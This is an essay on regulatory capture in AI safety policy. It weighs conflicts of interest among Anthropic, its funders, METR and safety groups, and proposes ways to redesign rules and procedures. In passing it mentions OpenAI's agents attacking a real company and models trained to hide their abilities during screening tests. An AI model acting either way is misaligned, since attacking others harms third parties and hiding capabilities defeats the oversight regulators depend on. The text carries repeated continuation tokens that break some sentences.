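Accusing others of regulatory capture can also be a way of lobbying against a rule. Andreessen and Sacks may well believe what they say about capture, but both are venture capitalists. The same applies to election money. Sledge reports that OpenAI's president and investors funded Leading the Future. Someone who distrusts Public First because of Amodei's donation should distrust Leading the Future for the same reason.

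If a company that would profit supports a rule and a company that would lose opposes it, your estimate ends up at 45%, close to where it began. Many fights over AI bills are like this, so counting the companies on each side is almost useless. Support from ten profiting companies would raise your estimate to 76% if each judged the rule independently, but companies that share incentives and a trade association rarely do.

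Unexpected positions, such as Joe Lonsdale's criticism of rules that could have enriched him as an Anthropic investor, deserve more attention. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and one of Anthropic's first investors. As Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that it and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, so he was no longer risking his own money, but a slowdown could still shrink a gift worth billions.

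Conviction can bias people as much as money can. A campaigner who has warned of catastrophe for ten years may struggle to admit a mistake, and an engineer who loves building models may struggle to believe that the models are dangerous. In both cases, the question is again whether the person would have said the same thing if the rule were bad.

### Whether the process was fair

Suppose a legislature could pass the same safety law either after open hearings or after private meetings with three large companies. The law would make people equally safe either way, but many political philosophers would consider it less legitimate if it followed the private meetings, meaning that people who had no say in it would have less reason to accept its authority. Democracy promises citizens an equal say, and officials break that promise when they meet a large company and ignore a small developer or a worried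 parent.

There is good evidence of unequal access. Industry dominated the meetings that senior European Commission members held about AI in 2023, and Anthropic circulated its federal bill confidentially. Safety advocates have privileged access too. Their largest funder has supported Horizon, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of fellows in congressional offices. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on laws in which their backers have a stake.

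Election spending can distort the process without changing anyone's mind. Sledge describes a new kind of super PAC, modelled on a cryptocurrency committee called Fairshake, that builds up a huge fund to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules. A legislator who saw what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores might decide not to write an AI bill.

Pluralists reply that democracies have always made laws through bargaining between interests. James Madison argued in 1787 that factions were unavoidable, and that a large republic was safer because it would contain too many for one to dominate. Robert Dahl's 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, found that different groups got their way on different issues. On the pluralist view, a process is fair if rival interests can organise and check one another. E. E. Schattschneider had objected in 1960 that the pluralist chorus "sings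 with a strong upper-class accent", because business organises more easily than everyone else.

The pluralist account fits AI policy fairly well where the affected interests are organised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, venture capitalists and safety groups have fought one another, and each has lost at least once. It fits badly for future founders and for people who might die in an AI accident, because neither group has lobbyists. It fits worst when an agency negotiates in secret, because nobody can organise against terms they haven't seen.

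Unequal access is also a problem when governments decide not to regulate. The companies that wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047 had far better access to him than most Californians did. If the process was unfair, legislators have a reason to hold open hearings and decide again, but not a reason to favor either outcome.

### Money and careers in common

Nobody has shown that Yandle's churches took money from bootleggers. AI safety groups and AI companies have closer and better-documented ties, through donors, staff and friendships.

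Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the funders on its list. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* noted in March 2026 that Coefficient had funded AI safety since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so neither company can have bought Coefficient's original interest in the subject. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, but these dates are easy to check.

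The funding's independence is less clear today. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna declined to name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake, so outsiders can't tell whether a higher share price will mean more money for safety groups.

Much more money from AI is likely to follow. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued these pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. In late November the company was worth about $1 trillion, which would make the pledges worth nearly $100 billion if the founders still owned the same percentages of it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $250 million.

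The bulletin also forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, which looks too high. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in total that year. About half is for global health charities, and the rest has to cover AI safety and all its other causes.

Anthropic may also become a large donor itself. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that might make large donations to nonprofits. It promised that none of the fund's shares would pay for lobbying or political giving. But a nonprofit can also influence a law by publishing research that legislators read, so the promise addresses only part of the problem.

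The Next Web points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for examining AI companies will fall too, whether or not their models have become safer. This also means that groups examining an AI company could come to depend on its success. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded to the wider suspicion by saying "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

People also move between these organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* reports that Dario Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's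 employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

### The dispute over METR

These ties matter most for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents. In September 2026 Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators AI companies should invite inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its assessments.

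Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges says an accountant that close to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has more than 5,000. METR uses free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models, and Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million that Coefficient had given to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits that this can't be proved. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

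METR acknowledges the free tokens. It says that it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Some other groups have looser policies. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had no published policy in March on donations from employees of large AI companies.

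METR's policy rules out direct payment from Anthropic but not friendships with its staff. Gyges's best points are therefore the social ties and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, because neither requires a hidden payment. Still, it is not obvious who would do better. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. For now, Anthropic's options are evaluators it pays and unpaid ones who know its staff.

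### Whether the ties have bought agreement

Advocates with ties to Anthropic have sometimes disagreed with it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how some prominent safety figures broke with the company before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Anthropic "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety concerns. Safety advocates were also among the harshest critics of Anthropic's leaked bill.

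Donors could also influence groups' work without telling anyone what to write, by funding only the groups that already agree with them, and this is harder to rule out. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt AI development, and has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have refused because it thought the group's work was ineffective.

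*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts that Anthropic's employees will fund similar groups without coordinating, because they share friends, information and a financial interest in the company. The essay also considers reasons to doubt this. Employees of drug companies donate to critics of their industry, and government funding for AI safety is growing. The prediction will be easier to test once the new donors have made their grants.

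If the ties do bias safety groups, they may bias them towards weak rules. Anthropic's shareholders profit when the company builds and sells better models, so they have a reason to prefer safety work that doesn't slow it down. Karnofsky has openly argued for such measures, although he may do so because he thinks companies will actually adopt them. On this evidence, Yew and Judge's worry that safety work helps companies avoid binding law is more plausible than Sacks's claim that Anthropic promotes strict regulation to hurt start-ups. However, Anthropic's shareholders could still benefit from strict rules that mainly burdened its competitors.

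### The case for distrusting the coalition

The best case for distrusting self-interested supporters is that legislators have to rely on testimony, so it matters who gives it. Nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, companies hold much of the evidence, and outsiders need permission to examine the companies' most capable models. Legislators would normally ask an independent expert, but many experts have worked at these companies, have friends there, or may soon depend on grants from their shareholders.

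Ties like these can make an expert's agreement much less informative. Suppose a company that would profit from a rule endorses it, which raises your estimate of the chance that the rule is good to 53%. A safety group then endorses it too. If the group judges for itself, and would endorse 80% of good rules and 20% of bad ones, your estimate rises to 82%. If there is an even chance that the group follows the company instead of judging for itself, your estimate rises only to 63%. If the group always follows the company, your estimate stays at 53%.

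Shared beliefs can do similar damage even if nobody pays anyone. Advocates, evaluators and company researchers who learned about AI risk from the same few people may all sincerely make the same mistake.

### The case for setting the coalition aside

The best reply is that some of the evidence doesn't depend on the coalition's word. OpenAI's models attacked a real company, which is hard to fake. But The Next Web notes that the outside investigators were a researcher from Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and two from METR, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. A sceptic can therefore question the investigators' interpretation of the attack, but not that it happened.

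The history also fits poorly with the idea that companies created the safety movement to serve their own interests, since the movement existed first. According to Nolan, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. When safety groups sponsored their first major bill, SB 1047, the largest companies fought it.

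Someone who distrusts and ignores every self-interested supporter and opponent is only back at 50% and still has to read the arguments. Rejecting every rule that has a self-interested supporter would mean rejecting meat inspection, the Montreal Protocol and scrubber requirements. It would also let a company block any rule it disliked by endorsing it.

Both cases are partly right. The ties between Anthropic and a friendly safety group are a good reason not to count their endorsements as independent, but the ties are weak evidence that a particular law is bad.

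### What should move a fair judge

A fair judge would rely first on evidence that people without a stake can check, and would use testimony only for questions that evidence leaves open. The weight testimony deserves depends partly on whether people formed their views before they had a stake. Karnofsky and Moskovitz were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so it is unlikely that they adopted the concern to help the company. Their early funding is weaker support for their later views on how fast Anthropic should build, because by then they had ties to the company. It is also fair to ask whether investors who oppose AI rules opposed similar rules before they had money in AI.

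A group's behaviour after a gift would be stronger evidence than the gift itself. If a safety group took money from Anthropic's shareholders and soon dropped its objections to a bill the company wanted, its endorsements should count for much less, unless it could point to new evidence or a change in the bill. If it kept opposing the company on bills that mattered, the money would be less of a concern. A company's support would also count for more if it continued after legislators removed the clauses that burdened its rivals.

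METR's work inside Anthropic could be a particularly clear test of Gyges's argument. The argument will look weaker if METR publishes a finding that seriously embarrasses the company and still keeps its access. If Anthropic ends the arrangement after a critical report, Gyges will have been right about who controls it. A series of favourable reports would be harder to interpret, because the company might be safe or the evaluator might be friendly to it.

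## Changing the rule or the procedure to limit capture

A safety law might reduce the chance of a catastrophe while one of its clauses protects the company that proposed it, so an accusation of capture can be partly right even when the danger is real. To reduce the danger without rewarding the company, legislators can rewrite the clause or change how they write and enforce such laws.

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which it describes as powerful organisations using regulation to "unjustly enrich themselves". Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper gives three reasons: the subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold most of the power. Officials therefore depend on those companies for information, and few legislators want to vote against something called a safety law. A small number of companies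 can also organise easily, as Stigler's theory predicts.

According to the same summary, a captured rule could entrench the largest companies and harm both smaller developers and the public. By Metcalf's definition, this is unjust as well as wasteful, since some people lose money or a livelihood only because others had the power to shape the rule. He also finds the existing remedies insufficient or poorly developed, according to the summary. None of the remedies below eliminates the problem, but some remove much of a sponsor's gain with modest drawbacks.

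### Changes to the rule

Legislators could set a safety target instead of requiring a particular test, so that no company gains from having designed the test. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives an example of such a target, that an AI model should not make it easier for someone outside a government to develop a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do.

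The drawback is that someone has to judge whether a model meets the target. Drug companies can rely on established methods for running clinical trials, but Hadfield says AI evaluation has no comparable science. If nobody can measure a target, any company can claim to have met it. Legislators could name one acceptable test and let developers use another if they show it is at least as good. The company behind the named test would keep a small advantage, but its rivals would not have to copy its methods.

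Duties that grow with a developer's size reduce the advantage that large companies get from fixed compliance costs. SB 53 spares small companies, but a company takes on the full duties at once when its revenue passes $500 million. Legislators could instead phase the duties in, requiring a quarter of the work at $500 million in revenue and all of it at $2 billion. At the invented compliance cost of $20 million a year for the full duties, a company would then spend 1% of its revenue on compliance at both points, instead of 4% at the first. But the smaller company might release an equally dangerous model after taking only a quarter of the precautions.

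*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends duties in proportion to a model's capabilities. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a computing threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover ordinary models, including those of small companies that may be unable to comply. He would regulate frontier companies as a whole, which avoids outdated thresholds but could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

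Testing directly for dangerous abilities deals with both problems, but developers would have to test a model before anyone knew which duties applied to it. A free public screening test would spare small developers the cost of testing, but taxpayers would pay for it, and a developer might train a model to hide its abilities during the test.

Rules so often reward established companies by exempting products already on the market that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* treats the exemption as a special case of Yandle's theory. Legislators can remove the reward by holding old and new models to the same standard, but a hospital that relies on an old model might then lose it immediately. A one-year deadline would give the developer time to test the model, but would leave a possibly dangerous product in use for that year.

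Equal terms are harder to define for open-weight models. A duty to recall dangerous models favours closed developers, while a complete exemption would favour open-weight developers and any company that managed to describe its model as open. Ball would allow separate standards. For example, a law could drop the recall duty for open-weight models but require stricter testing before release. Closed developers could then no longer use that duty to get rid of free competitors. But nobody can undo an open release, so a mistake in testing would do more harm than with a closed model.

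Legislators also have to choose which companies in the supply chain a rule applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026; preprint 2025) presents a mathematical model of one company that develops a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the second company can make the finished product less safe than no regulation would, because the developer expects its customer to do more safety work and so does less itself. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. These results are theoretical, but they are a reason to be careful with proposals like IBM's in 2023 to regulate particular uses of AI and not the underlying technology.

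An expiry date forces a rule's supporters to win the argument again, which threatens the lasting protection that Yandle expected from these bargains. But it also invites another round of lobbying, and a safety rule could lapse just as models become more dangerous. Legislators can avoid much of this by putting the expiry date on the relief companies get from a rule, not on their duties. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act did this by limiting preemption of state laws to three years. Companies would have had to return to Congress to keep that benefit, while their safety duties continued.

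Congress could also avoid broad preemption by setting a federal minimum and leaving states free to require more. Developers could not use a weak national law to escape a strict state one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that uneven rules create havens for companies that want to avoid regulation, and a national minimum would stop a state from becoming one. But developers might face different extra duties in many states. Congress could reduce the duplication by making states accept a federal safety report on any topic it already covers. States could still pass badly designed rules, or rules that favour a local company.

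### Changes to the procedure

Better wording helps less if officials get most of their information from the companies they regulate. Wei and colleagues, whose interviewees worried most about weak regulation, recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. Outside organisations already pay for some government positions because no public money is available. Public funding would end that dependence, but officials could still hope for a better-paid job later. One interviewee expected AI companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first rules. Wei and colleagues suggest paying officials more and setting stricter limits on the jobs they may take afterwards, but warn that such limits could deprive agencies of people who know the industry.

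More expertise would not necessarily produce stricter laws. Another interviewee said that technical staff in Congress sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. That is an improvement if that regulation is badly designed, but not if it is the only kind that would work.

Public experts also need information that companies have not selected for them. Hadfield proposes a confidential government registry of frontier models. Developers would report each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so officials could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration.

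An official could also abuse that power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* says a regulator might force companies to help intelligence services, demand backdoors into their systems, or punish a company that had lost political favour. Birhane and colleagues likewise describe governments as participants in capture, not only its victims. A registry would be safer if officials had to give reasons for a suspension and a court could review it within days.

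Wei and colleagues also want researchers to have independent funding, and access to the computing power and data that academics now often get from companies. A researcher who didn't need a company's help would risk less by criticising it. This would take public money, and the new funders could steer research too, so having several funders would be better than having one.

Another remedy is to require legislators who introduce text from a company or campaign group to publish the original and name its author. If a member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft under such a rule, readers could have compared it with the company's public framework without a leak. The rule would also provide better evidence of whether a company had changed a law. But a lobbyist could avoid disclosure by describing a clause over the phone, and small campaign groups would have more paperwork.

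Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would do much to limit industry influence. One thought disclosing officials' meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Another said the most important stage comes before a proposal exists, because its basic form is settled then. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend giving the public and civil society groups access at that stage, although more consultation would slow lawmaking. They call their remedies preliminary. Many interviewees thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture, such as officials' deference to famous executives and engineers.

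Independent review of costs is an older remedy. Agencies send their major rules, with estimates of costs and benefits, to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which the economist Susan Dudley ran from 2007 to 2009. Its staff can send a rule back. They can also ask whether a cheaper rule would work as well, a question bootleggers would prefer to avoid. This review resembles the work that led Yandle to his theory.

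Dudley's experience also shows that such reviews can be political, because a reviewer who is independent of the agency still answers to the president. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency planned a separate seasonal limit on ozone to protect plants. Dudley's office objected, President Bush sided with it, and the agency applied its limit for human health to plants as well. The office reviews agencies' rules, not statutes, so it would never have examined SB 53. Reviewers of AI rules would also find it much easier to estimate the cost of an audit than the value of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, which could bias them against safety rules.

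American agencies must also invite public comments on most new rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

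Tran and colleagues measured what agencies received, not how it affected their decisions. They also left out submissions shorter than two pages, including more than 8,000 from individuals. Earlier research they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A few organisations made over half of the citations in which commenters cited their own work, so agencies could ask commenters to disclose who produced and paid for the research they cite. Agencies could also explain which evidence led them to change a rule. Both steps would take staff time, and companies could still lobby agencies privately.

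### Three ways to move regulation outside government

Some proposals would give private organisations much of the work of regulating AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license competing private regulators and require every developer to hire one. Ball proposes licensed private bodies that developers could choose to join. The R Street Institute favours private ordering, in which companies, customers, insurers and industry groups make rules among themselves without a new law.

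| | Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Ball's private governance | Private ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | Yes | No, but members get protection from some lawsuits | No |
| Who sets the standard? | Government sets the goal and private regulators choose the methods | Licensed private bodies | Companies and the people they deal with |
| Who picks the checker? | The developer | The developer | The developer, its customer or its insurer |
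| What if the checker is too lenient? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence | It may lose its reputation |

Hadfield and Clark explain how their plan could reduce the risk of biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license only companies whose methods justified "high confidence" that a model would not help people make certain biological toxins. The testing companies would compete on price and efficiency, but could lose their licences if they failed to meet the government's goal. The government might also limit each company's market share, so that if it closed a bad one, developers could still find another. American stockbrokers, by contrast, have only one private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

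Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder, because they do not need campaign donations and would lose all their business if they lost their licence. She offers no data for this. Her argument also fits frontier AI poorly because the market has so few customers. If three regulators shared six developers equally, a regulator would lose half its customers if one developer left over its strictness. The government could assign regulators at random, but this would remove much of the competition that the plan relies on.

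Developers could also try to influence the expert group. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of which regulator was best, so the experts would have to judge methods instead of results. Jack Clark has an interest in the proposal because he co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators. He and Hadfield published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed, but he worked at OpenAI, another AI developer, at the time.

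Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to work out how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, rewarding regulators for each unsafe company they catch can discourage them from investing in good tests. Companies can see whether a regulator has made that investment, and if it has, they may behave safely. The regulator then catches nobody and can't recover its costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

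Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 and poor testing costs nothing, the government pays *g* per company, and companies behave safely only when the testing is good. If regulators are rewarded for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator earns −1 and a poor one earns 0. Under the recommended scheme, a good regulator earns *g* − 1 and a poor one earns 0 because it misses the unsafe behaviour, so good testing is worthwhile whenever *g* is greater than 1. This works only if the government can find out what a regulator missed, so the government would still need its own experts.

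Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies that are independent of industry. Each body would publish safety standards and audit its member developers once a year. In return, nobody could sue a member for harm caused by other people's misuse of its model, unless the member had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI with electricity and telephone networks, whose suppliers are not liable for crimes their customers commit. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first AI standards, and that lawsuits would be hardest on open-weight developers, who can never control their models as tightly as closed developers.

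A bootlegger would want the legal protection more than anything else in this plan. Large developers are the most attractive companies to sue, so they would gain the most, while a start-up that could not afford certification could still be sued. Someone harmed by a developer's ordinary carelessness might receive no compensation. Developers could capture the scheme by joining the most lenient body or by persuading the commission to license a lenient one. Ball would let the commission close a body that ignored violations, and he expects some bodies to specialise in start-ups or open-weight models. Legislators could also cap damages instead of banning lawsuits. Developers would then gain less from the plan, but fewer of them might volunteer.

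Private ordering gives companies no new regulator to capture and puts no new legal barrier in front of start-ups. Companies can still capture private rules, as the makers of steel conduit did when they packed a standards meeting to keep out plastic conduit. A cloud provider that also develops AI could write contract safety terms that suit its own models. Public opinion might offer some protection. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% said the same of its benefits. R Street blames safety advocates for stoking such fears, but worried customers give developers a reason to prove their models are safe.

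Insurance might also help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds "considerable potential" for this in frontier AI. But it also finds that, without changes to liability law, developers would probably escape liability for some harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because victims could not prove which system was responsible. Insurers would have little reason to prevent those harms. Private ordering is therefore weakest at protecting strangers who have no contract with the developer, and they are the people for whom a safety law matters most.

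For catastrophic risks, Hadfield and Clark's plan looks like the best of these three because developers cannot opt out and the public sets the goal. It would also require the most of government, which would have to judge the private regulators without relying on the industry.

### Rewriting a clause

Suppose several large developers belong to an imaginary group called the Frontier Safety Consortium and support a bill with this clause:

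> (a) Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer must pass the Frontier Safety Consortium's test for biological-weapons risk.
>
> (b) The developer must be able to withdraw every copy of the model.
>
> (c) This section does not apply to models released before it takes effect.
>
> (d) No state may enforce its own law on the safety of AI models.

The danger is real, but every part of the clause also helps the consortium's members. They already run the test, keep their models on their own computers, have products on the market and would like to be free of state laws. A legislator could replace it with this:

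> (a) Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer must submit it to the Agency's free screening test for biological-weapons risk. (b) If the model fails, the developer may not release it until a licensed evaluator finds that it gives people no significant help in making such a weapon beyond what they could get without AI. The evaluator may accept any sound method of testing. (c) The Agency must assign evaluators at random and publish the reasons for their decisions, leaving out dangerous details. (d) If users could remove the model's safeguards after release, the evaluator must test the model with those safeguards removed. (e) A model already on the market may stay there for one year while its developer complies. (f) States may require more, but must accept the evaluator's report on any question it covers.

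The new version would cost the public more. The Agency would have to design a screening test, keep it secret enough that developers could not train for it, and license enough evaluators to avoid long delays. The lower threshold would cover more models, although most should pass the screening and face no further requirements. Random assignment would sometimes give a developer an evaluator who did not know its systems well.

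Closed developers would still have an advantage, because subsection (d) is harder on open-weight models. The legislator could remove this advantage by letting evaluators test those models with their safeguards in place, but a terrorist would remove the safeguards. The advantage is a side effect of protecting the public, unlike the consortium's control of the test, which the legislator could end without making anyone less safe.

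The consortium might withdraw its support after these changes. That would be evidence that it had wanted the advantages more than the protection, but the bill could also lose the votes it needed. The legislator would then have to decide which advantages to restore. Extending the one-year limit for existing models might do the least harm, since it would delay the protection without permanently weakening it.
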